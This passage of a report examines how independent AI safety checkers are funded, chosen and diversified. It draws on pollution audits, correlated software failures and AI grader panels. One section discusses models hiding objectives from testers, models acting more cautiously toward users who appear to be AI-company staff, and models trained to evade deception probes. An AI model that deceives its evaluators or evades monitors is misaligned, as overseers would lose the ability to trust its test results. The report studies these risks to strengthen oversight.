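Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audits. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

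- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, so the plant paid nothing.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
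- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

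| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of readings for all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have reported readings low enough to pass and too ordinary to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some auditors still made up readings, as the first two rows show.

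Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the reform didn't work by attracting more honest people. It's also unlikely that the extra income alone made auditors more careful, since a firm could have spent it on better work at every plant it audited.

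Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for a good part of the average reduction. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

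The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because nearly all the reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when pollution was above the limit by a factor of less than one and a half.

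### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together in their Gujarat experiment, because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment is therefore not proof that taking payment out of the client's hands is enough by itself.

Some evidence suggests which parts of the new system mattered. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, interrupting a steady decline. No such jump occurred at the other plants, so the bonus probably helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks mattered by themselves. Auditors under the old system, who hadn't expected back-checks, reported more accurately after one of their plants received one.

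Duflo and colleagues also give reasons why each part would probably be weak alone. Without back-checks, a better-paid auditor could still pocket the money or accept a bribe. If auditors were back-checked but not assigned, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business. If they were assigned but their fees were not controlled, the fees might not cover the cost of the work. This is reasoning rather than data, but it fits the failure of Gujarat's older safeguards, none of which stopped a plant from picking an agreeable auditor.

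Part of this package is hard to copy for AI checks. In a pollution audit, a college can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a number that everyone accepts. A second team can likewise rerun a test of how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, and a payer could reward the first team if the results match. But nobody can back-check a judgement such as "very low" against a true value, so a bonus for agreement would reward checkers for guessing what the next team would say.

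### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

A weak check can mislead people. In the 2000s, the company TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites, which displayed its seal to reassure visitors. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* examined more than 500,000 popular sites, using safety data from SiteAdvisor, a service whose advisory board he sat on. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference persisted when his *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* compared only complex commercial sites.

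Edelman's explanation is that dishonest sites have more to gain from looking respectable. Suppose 2.5% of all sites are dishonest, and 25% of dishonest sites apply for a seal, compared with 10% of honest ones. If the certifier approves everyone, 6% of sites with the seal will be dishonest. If it catches half of the dishonest applicants, the share falls to 3.1%, which is still higher than the 2.5% among all sites. It has to catch more than 60% of them before a site with the seal is more likely to be honest than the average site.

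TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Even if both claims were true, the seal could still be unreliable, because neither shows how many of the dishonest applicants were among the 12%. TRUSTe's stronger objection was that its standards concerned privacy and informed choice, which isn't quite what SiteAdvisor measured. In 2014, however, it settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived consumers through the seal programme.

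In Stahl and Strausz's model, only good sellers buy certificates, because bad sellers know they would fail. The sites certified by TRUSTe show how bad sellers can become the more likely buyers when failure is unlikely. An AI developer's decision to hire a checker is therefore a good sign only if the checker often fails the developers it checks.

### How AI checkers earn their living

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), the proposal that set out the four assurance levels for AI audits, describes a field funded by both charity and payments from AI companies. The contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders seldom learn what a developer paid or what it asked for in return.

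METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. Most of its money comes from charitable donors, and a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from developers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, gave this free access as an example in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* when she wrote that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She also wrote that METR was open to donations from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, provided that these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR has apparently tightened this rule since.

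An evaluator that refuses money from AI developers still has to worry about whether they will let it test their models again, because it can't do its work without access to models, however much funding it gets from donors.

AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, promotes independent audits and studies how to do them. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, whose money METR would refuse. Brundage says these donations show that insiders want more accountability: "These are people who know where the bodies are buried." He may be right, but a reader can't tell whether a donor is a worried engineer or someone hoping for favorable treatment. Another donor is the AI Underwriting Company, an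 insurance business that could gain if insurance policies routinely required audits.

Commercial firms work for whoever hires them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI complained that many existing evaluations look only at performance and omit, for example, how often a model writes insecure software. Brundage and colleagues name FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs among the specialists that test whether safeguards resist attack.

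Kalkar and colleagues write that, after promising to host outside evaluators in September 2026, Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture built around Claude, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Even if the evaluation fees created no bias, Accenture would still have a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe, because it sells services that depend on Claude.

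Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite a precedent from accounting, in which Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Nobody has shown that Accenture has softened a verdict, but a rule covering only audit fees wouldn't address the conflict of interest. Outsiders would need to know the value of the whole business relationship.

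### Taking the choice away from the developer

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay into a common fund. Neither the companies nor the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that check them would have a say in governing the administrator that runs the fund. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. An allocation committee would first judge their competence and security, then compare prices only among those that were good enough. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't request a more lenient one.

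The administrator would pay the checker for completed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favorable verdict. It also wouldn't pay more for a longer list of failures, because that would give the checker a reason to exaggerate. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original checker could veto.

This is the AI proposal closest to the Gujarat reform, with assignment, central payment and some back-checking. But a committee rather than a lottery would pick the IVO, so companies could lobby it. Quality reviews would affect future assignments, which is a slower and vaguer reward than the Gujarat bonus. The proposal also needs several bodies that don't exist yet.

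Kalkar and colleagues take the idea of compulsory fees partly from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that has supervised American auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Public companies and stockbrokers must fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its budget. The PCAOB is a good precedent for collecting fees, but not for how to spend them, because its fees pay for supervising auditors and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Three former heads of the Commission had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but the law that created the board did not include this requirement.

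The PCAOB checks auditors' work but does not assign auditors to clients, which resembles an arrangement that Duflo and colleagues expected to be weak. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would probably be easier to set up than a pooled levy, and fear of inspection would give checkers something to weigh against the fear of losing a client.

British financial regulation offers a compromise. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person". The bank always pays, but the regulator can choose the reviewer itself. If a client's leverage comes mainly from choosing its reviewer, this arrangement could provide much of the benefit of a pool without the need to create one.

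Koivula and Tlaie suggest a fund that wouldn't need a law. Leading developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in mid-2025. An audit with access to staff and internal documents costs $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution could pay for several. An independent nonprofit would choose the assessors, pay them, and rotate them after a set period.

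The weakness is that companies could leave the fund. Suppose four developers each give $20 million a year and the fund's assessors publish a harsh report about one of them. If that developer withdraws, the fund loses a quarter of its income, and its managers would know this before publishing the report. An assessor with only one client would lose more, but the fund still might not survive a dispute with two members at once.

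| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Remaining pressure on the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | The developer | The developer | It may lose the contract |
| Auditee-pays with a PCAOB-style overseer | The developer | The developer, which also pays a compulsory fee for oversight | It may lose the contract, but also fears inspection |
| Review ordered by a regulator, as in Britain | The regulator or the company | The company | It depends on who makes the appointment |
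| Voluntary industry fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | The fund | Developers that choose to join | Members may leave |
| Compulsory pooled levy (Kalkar and colleagues) | An allocation committee | All the companies that the law covers | Companies may lobby over rules and appointments |

Brundage and colleagues considered several of these models, along with payment by insurers, and recommended none because there is so little evidence. That is fair, and the case for taking the choice of checker away from the developer is still mostly theoretical. In the model of ratings shopping, up-front fees don't stop issuers from publishing only the best rating. Duflo and colleagues expected that central payment without random assignment would still leave plants with a reason to shop for a lenient auditor, but their experiment didn't test this separately. If they are right, paying the auditor through an intermediary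 would change little if the developer could still choose the auditor.

### Donors have wishes too

Charitable funding can avoid one conflict of interest. A donor usually has no stake in whether a particular model passes, so it has no reason to punish an evaluator for its verdict. METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as part of how the organisation keeps its research accurate.

Donors care about which risks are tested. Somebody who gives money because they fear an AI catastrophe will pay for tests of catastrophic risk, but is unlikely to pay for an audit of software that screens job applicants. They may also prefer evaluators who share their fear. Even an honest evaluator could come to see danger too readily if it depends on such donors, or miss danger if it depends on developers.

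Reliance on a single donor makes this worse. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists two grants from one foundation, Coefficient Giving: $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI mostly measures what models can do and doesn't certify their safety, but its grants show how concentrated this sort of funding can be. Nobody would call a checker independent if it got that much from one developer, and it is reasonable to ask what would happen to a checker that published something its main donor hated.

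Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. Critics also object to evaluators' ties to the AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the top companies.

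METR replied that it takes no money from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluate their models.

The reply about timing answers the specific charge, at least about the board seat. The general worry is harder to dismiss, because an evaluator who has friends at a developer, or may want a job there, can feel pressure without being paid. However, the two complaints imply opposite errors, since ties to effective altruism should make METR too pessimistic and ties to developers should make it too lenient. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey doesn't fit either pattern very well, because METR rejected the company's argument but accepted the reassuring conclusion.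 One review can't settle the matter, and opposite biases may not cancel out.

Excluding everyone with such ties would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. They recommend disclosing financial relationships and requiring waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Applying the same rules to donors would mean publishing how much each one gave, and perhaps capping the share of funding that any one donor may provide. METR once had a cap of this kind for company employees, and it has no obvious reason to worry less about a foundation.

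## How different the checkers should be

Evaluators from one small community may make the same mistakes even if nobody pressures them. How much outsiders gain from a second check depends largely on correlated error, the tendency of several checkers to miss the same flaw.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of two checkers has a probability p of missing it. If their misses have correlation r, the probability that both miss it is:

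p² + r·p(1 − p)

If the misses are unrelated, r is 0 and only p² remains. The other term is the covariance, which measures how much more often the two miss together than unrelated checkers would. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each checker's result has variance p(1 − p), and the covariance is r times that. When r is 1, the sum is p, so the second checker adds nothing.

In the table, the first checker always misses 20% of flaws.

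| Second checker | Flaws it misses | Correlation with the first | Flaws both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Equally good, similar | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Equally good, identical | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Weaker, independent | 30% | 0 | 6% |

The weaker independent checker leaves half as many flaws undiscovered as the better but similar one. The weaker checker could miss up to 60% of flaws and still be as useful a second opinion, since 0.2 × 0.6 is also 12%. But skill is easier to observe than independence. If the checker who misses 30% has a correlation above about 0.33 with the first checker, it loses this advantage.

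The insurer in the earlier example was 70% confident in a developer's safeguards, and 88% confident after outsiders tested them and published a pass. A pass from a second, independent team with an equally good test would raise that to 96%. If the two teams' results had a correlation of 0.5, it would rise to 92%. If the second team always agreed with the first, paying for its check would leave the insurer's confidence at 88%.

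### Working apart and working differently

Software engineers studied this problem long before anyone checked AI models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the teams' mistakes are unrelated.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more.

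Six of the programs never failed, and the rest passed more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. Unrelated failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two of the 1,255, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the common mistakes, so neither distance nor experience prevented them.

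This was one small problem, and most of the programmers were inexperienced. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, also point out that a majority vote of three of these programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some trios were worse than some single programs.

Teams that never talk can still fail on the same problems because some problems are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed with a model in 1985. Suppose a testing method misses 5% of one half of all flaws and 35% of the other half, or 20% overall. Two separate teams that use it will both miss 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.35² = 6.25% of flaws, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent. If one team misses a flaw, the flaw is probably a hard one, so the other team's chance of missing it rises from 20% to 31%.

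*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended this model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Suppose the second team's method is strong where the first team's is weak, so it misses 35% of the first half and 5% of the second. It still misses 20% overall, but now only 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75% of flaws get past both teams, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

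Using different methods can therefore help more than just working separately. This is the argument for methodological diversity in AI checks, where checkers of the same claim differ in their methods, data, assumptions and staff. But nobody knows in advance which flaws a method is bad at finding. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one real set of data, from an experiment in which researchers deliberately put errors into programs, though Littlewood and colleagues call that case "rather a contrived one". They conclude that the degree of dependence has to be measured.

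AI checkers could be measured in a similar way, by planting known flaws in a set of models and recording which flaws each team finds. This would take many planted flaws. With 50 flaws and two teams that each miss 20%, about two flaws would escape both teams if their misses were independent, and about six if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Luck could easily hide that difference. With 200 flaws, the figures would be about 8 and 24. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, or hard to find for different reasons.

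### Two arguments for one claim

Checkers can use different kinds of evidence as well as different tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood examined whether diversity could increase confidence in a claim about a system, as it can increase the reliability of the system itself, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. Littlewood and Wright (2007) then worked through a case in detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*.

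The claim is that a safety system will fail less than once in every thousand times it is needed. One "leg" of the argument is a long series of test runs without a failure (4,602 in the first two examples below). The other is a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification. The tests rely on an "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was right, and the proof relies on the specification. Either could be wrong, and someone who misunderstood the task when writing the specification may well have carried the misunderstanding into the oracle.

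In one example, either leg alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5%. That example conveniently assumes that a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle less likely. In another example, the specification and the oracle tend to be wrong together. Testing alone then leaves 7.4% doubt, the proof alone leaves 12%, and both together leave 6.2%. Treating the legs as independent and multiplying the two doubts would give 0.9%.

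A favorable result from a second leg can even reduce confidence. In an extreme example, 10,006 test runs without a failure had made an assessor 99.96% sure of the claim, and a successful proof then lowered this to 96.7%. The assessor had thought the software had only about a 1% chance of passing the proof if the specification was right, but was certain to pass if it was wrong. A pass therefore suggested a bad specification. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, but the reasoning is sound. If a model gets a perfect score on an honesty test that experts expected it to fail, they have some reason to suspect the test.

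### The same data and different answers

Teams can also disagree even when they have the same evidence. In *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams analysed the same records to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from 11% lower than lighter-skinned players' odds to almost three times as high, with a median estimate of 31% higher.

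The teams made different reasonable choices, such as which other facts about a player to take into account, and together used 21 different combinations of those facts. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the spread in their results.

This is compatible with the programming experiment, although the two look like opposites. The 29 teams varied in their judgement, but if the records had been wrong, all the teams would have been wrong. The same would be true of several teams analysing one developer's test logs. Readers could compare the teams' reports to see how much the conclusion depends on the analyst, which they couldn't learn from a single report, but they would learn nothing about transcripts the developer had left out.

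### Nine graders worth two

AI checkers increasingly rely on AI themselves. A test can produce far more transcripts than people can read, so another model often grades them. Several graders from different companies might seem to solve the problem of one grader's mistakes, and they are cheap. (Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming for the same reason, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.)

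The evidence so far is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on public leaderboards, including one with 349 models, and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement is chance, since two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, so replacing old graders with more accurate ones may make a panel less varied.

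*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put a number on the loss. Its panel of nine AI graders had an average error correlation of 0.39. A standard formula for the effective number of independent graders among k graders is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the formula gives the equivalent of about 2.2 independent graders. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They all tended to answer "contradiction" too often. Adding graders of the same sort would hardly help, because the formula approaches 1/r as k grows, so even a thousand of them would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones.

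Ten openly available models did somewhat better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), with an average correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5 independent graders. The researchers had predicted that graders from the same model family, or with the same style of instructions, would share more errors. Neither factor explained the overlap overall, although family mattered on one data set. Two graders that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Using a different model therefore adds some independence, but much less than people might expect when the models come from different companies.

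These studies could count shared errors because they already had the right answers. Safety checkers often have no answer key, so they can't tell from unanimous grades whether the graders are right. An obvious precaution would be to have people reread a random sample of the transcripts, including those on which all the graders agreed.

### Shared tests and shared backgrounds

Checkers who use the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions) share its faults. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of software weaknesses on which GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, could exploit 5% of one common type. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding (the prompts and tools around a model), and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several. Ten teams repeating the original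 test exactly would probably have confirmed the 5%.

Replication with the same method is still worth doing because it catches slips and misreporting. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as separate from testing with different methods. Readers need to know which took place, since "three independent teams confirmed the result" could describe either.

It's less clear how much staff backgrounds matter. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) notes that the best-known evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, are largely based in the US and Britain, and calls for a wider pool. A wider pool would have other benefits, such as letting countries check claims made under their own laws. But students at two universities 2,000 miles apart made the same mistakes in geometry, so a team in another country with the same textbooks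 and tests may miss the same problems.

Choosing checkers for competence can also make them less varied. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team's in every role. The people who best fit that description have worked at AI companies, where they learned what to look for and what not to worry about. Chiodo also worries that auditors who work in a developer's offices will befriend its staff and find it hard to criticise them. If every checker works under those conditions, they may all become lenient in the same way.

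### What observers of behaviour can't see

Most outside checks of AI models, whoever does them, consist of giving a model tasks and watching what it does. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such checks can't establish some of the most important safety claims, because a model that hides a dangerous objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. If they are right, no checker who relies on that record can tell the two models apart, and hiring more such checkers won't help.

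They don't reject behavioural tests in general. Such tests are enough, in their view, to show that a model has some ability, or to measure its bias. The problem lies with claims that something is absent, such as hidden objectives or deception. For those they want evidence from inside the model:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property, such as whether the model is being deceptive, from the numbers the model computes internally.
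- Activation patching changes some of those numbers to find out which parts of the model cause a behaviour.
- A before-and-after comparison looks at whether safety training created the relevant mechanism.

Even a poor method of checking can be valuable if it finds flaws that other methods can't. Suppose a fifth of serious flaws never appear in behavioural tests, and a behavioural checker misses 10% of the rest. One behavioural checker would miss 28% of all serious flaws, two independent ones would miss 20.8%, and a hundred would still miss 20%. But one behavioural checker and one inspector of the model's internals would together miss only 14%, even if the inspector missed half of all flaws at random.

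The claim of a shared blind spot is strictly true only of a model that hides its objective perfectly. If a model reveals its objective in one conversation out of a thousand, testers who hold 5,000 varied conversations have a better than 99% chance of seeing it at least once. Behavioural tests therefore do provide evidence against clumsy deception, and running more of them provides stronger evidence.

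That calculation fails if the model slips only when it detects no sign of a check. There is some evidence that models adjust to their audience. According to Krywko, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company employees. Older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

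But Transluce found this by watching behaviour. It kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity, and the differences between the answers revealed what the models were doing. Behavioural checkers therefore don't all have the same blind spot, and a well-designed test can uncover what many ordinary ones would miss. Chiodo suggests sampling what models do when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this won't reveal new problems before they happen.

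Dangers that come from people misusing a model are a further exception. Barnett and Thiergart also hold that behavioural tests can't show the upper limit of what a model can do, but they accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities, for instance because they had a version of the model without safety training. They doubt that current testers are good enough. This exception doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out.

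Looking inside models can miss problems too. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Researchers can only calculate such figures when they know which answers are deceptive, and a real hidden objective may not look like the ones in the experiment. A developer could also train a model to evade a probe. In another study they cite, teams with tools for examining a model's internals were better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the data, but access to the data may explain part of the difference.

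Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one weak assurance with another. They respond by requiring all three kinds of internal evidence, so that no single one is decisive. The two-legged argument gives some reason for caution, because the outside verifier would rerun the analysis with the developer's published code, and an error in that code could affect all three results. The verifier would at least control the test cases, and someone other than the developer would set the pass marks. In a secure computing environment, these analyses are also practical only for models well below the largest size.

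So watching a model's behaviour can provide some evidence against hidden objectives, contrary to the strong version of the claim. But when the worry is a model that behaves well for testers, several clean behavioural reports deserve much less weight than adding them up would suggest. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if behavioural evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or if internal evidence proved no better at separating safe models from deceptive ones.

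### What variety costs

Results from different methods are hard to compare. If one team reports that a model cheats in 4% of runs and another team reports 9% for a rival model, the second model may be worse, or its test may be harder. The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards already causes this problem.

Disagreement among checkers also gives a developer more reports to choose from, as with shopping for credit ratings. Somebody who wanted a reassuring answer and hired three of the 29 teams that analyzed the soccer data at random would have had a 69% chance of getting at least one that found no significant effect, even though all three teams were honest. Variety is therefore safe only if readers hear about every check, including those that went badly.

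Somebody must also decide what to do when the reports conflict. A majority vote can lose the benefit of using different methods. Suppose there are three kinds of flaw, and each of three checkers always catches a different kind and misses the other two. Together they catch every flaw, but each flaw gets only one vote, so a majority vote would confirm none of them. Three checkers using the same method would all catch one of the three kinds, and the vote would confirm those flaws. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for the best mix of methods under majority voting.

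The alternative is to count a safeguard as failed if any one checker fails it, but this produces more false alarms. If three independent teams each wrongly fail 5% of adequate safeguards, 14% of adequate safeguards will fail at least one check. A sensible middle course is to treat a single failure as a reason to investigate. Other teams can then try to reproduce the specific flaw, which is usually easier than finding it.

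The scarcest resource is skilled people. The field has perhaps a few hundred full-time outside evaluators, so spreading them over many methods could leave each team too small to apply its method well. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people are good both at drawing out a model's abilities and at a subject such as biosecurity, and that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality. A bad method isn't valuable just because it is unusual. Flipping a coin, for example, is independent of every other check and would catch half the flaws, but it would also fail half of the safe models.

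Keeping teams apart can also make some mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used separately written software in some of its aircraft. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, who catch mistakes in the requirements by talking to each other. AI checkers who aren't allowed to compare notes may similarly fail to notice that they have all misread a developer's claim.

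### What to standardise

Common standards would reduce most of these problems by making results comparable, setting a minimum quality and making it harder for developers to pick the checker they prefer. But if every checker has to use the same test, they will all miss the same flaws, and developers will learn to pass that test. The Frontier Model Forum wants shared benchmarks and evaluation frameworks, and also says that agreement between different methods strengthens confidence. Whether these two positions conflict depends on what the standard covers.

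A common reporting standard would do little to reduce variety among checkers, because they could still choose how to look for flaws. The standard could require all checkers to state which claim they tested, what access they had, what result would have counted as a failure and how often their method gives false alarms. This would make it easier to see why two checkers disagree.

A common test suits some claims better than others. Where people broadly agree on what failure looks like, as with bias or resistance to specified attacks, a fixed test gives customers a fair comparison. Seth and Sankarapu think the best existing example is Singapore's AI Verify programme, which turns principles into set tests and questionnaires. They don't think it settles questions about deception or hidden objectives. Nobody knows yet which method works for those questions, so making one compulsory would mostly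 ensure that everyone made the same mistakes.

Even for these harder claims, it would help if every team ran one small shared test before using its own methods. If two teams got different scores from the same model on the same test, the difference would have to come from the teams or from chance. Readers could then judge how much of the disagreement in the rest of the teams' reports came from the checkers rather than the model.

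Checkers probably won't diversify their methods on their own. A checker who uses the established method has less to explain to clients and needn't pay to develop a new one. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers study how parts fail together and change the designs so that backup systems fail differently, rather than relying on chance. In AI, a body that assigned checkers could similarly record which methods teams had already used on a claim and choose the next team for what it would do differently. A developer choosing its own second checker has little reason to look for the one most likely to find something new.

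## Whether findings change what developers do

Only the developer can fix a flaw that independent checkers find. Suppose a team discovers that a model's filter stops most requests for help with weapons but misses a third of those spread over several messages. The developer will change the filter only if it wants to or if somebody else gives it a reason.

### How a finding can have an effect

| What happens | What it needs |
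|---|---|
| The developer fixes the flaw | A finding specific enough to reproduce, and someone inside with the authority and budget to act on it |
| Customers or insurers react | A verdict they can see and understand, a stake in the harm, and another product to switch to |
| A regulator acts | Access to the finding, a rule that the flaw breaks, and the power to enforce it |
| A court uses the finding | An injured person, and evidence that the flaw contributed to the injury |

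A developer can act on a flaw fastest because it doesn't need to persuade anyone outside the company. But the engineer who hears about the flaw may have no power to delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues therefore want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for how the company responds to embedded evaluators. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, they would also go to a government agency as a last resort.

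Customers need to know the findings that affect them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a business using a model should learn how the model performs in the business's own setting, without seeing the developer's trade secrets. The same would apply to checks done for purchasing or insurance. A hospital that got such a report could refuse to renew its contract, but it would have much less reason to if the flaw endangered only people unconnected to the hospital.

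A regulator with a damning report may still have no rule to enforce. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found many of the promises too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

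Liability protected buyers best in the credence-goods experiments. A dated finding can help an injured person prove that the developer knew about the danger. A company that received a report in March and did nothing will struggle to argue in September that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

These pressures add up. Suppose fixing the filter would cost $3 million, mostly because it would delay a release. Ignoring the finding would cost $1 million in lost sales and a $1 million fine, so the developer ignores it. If the finding also raises the developer's chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by four percentage points, ignoring it costs another $2 million on average, and the developer fixes the filter.

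Miranda Bogen, who directs a governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The tools she listed were measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities.

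### What happened after 179 serious findings

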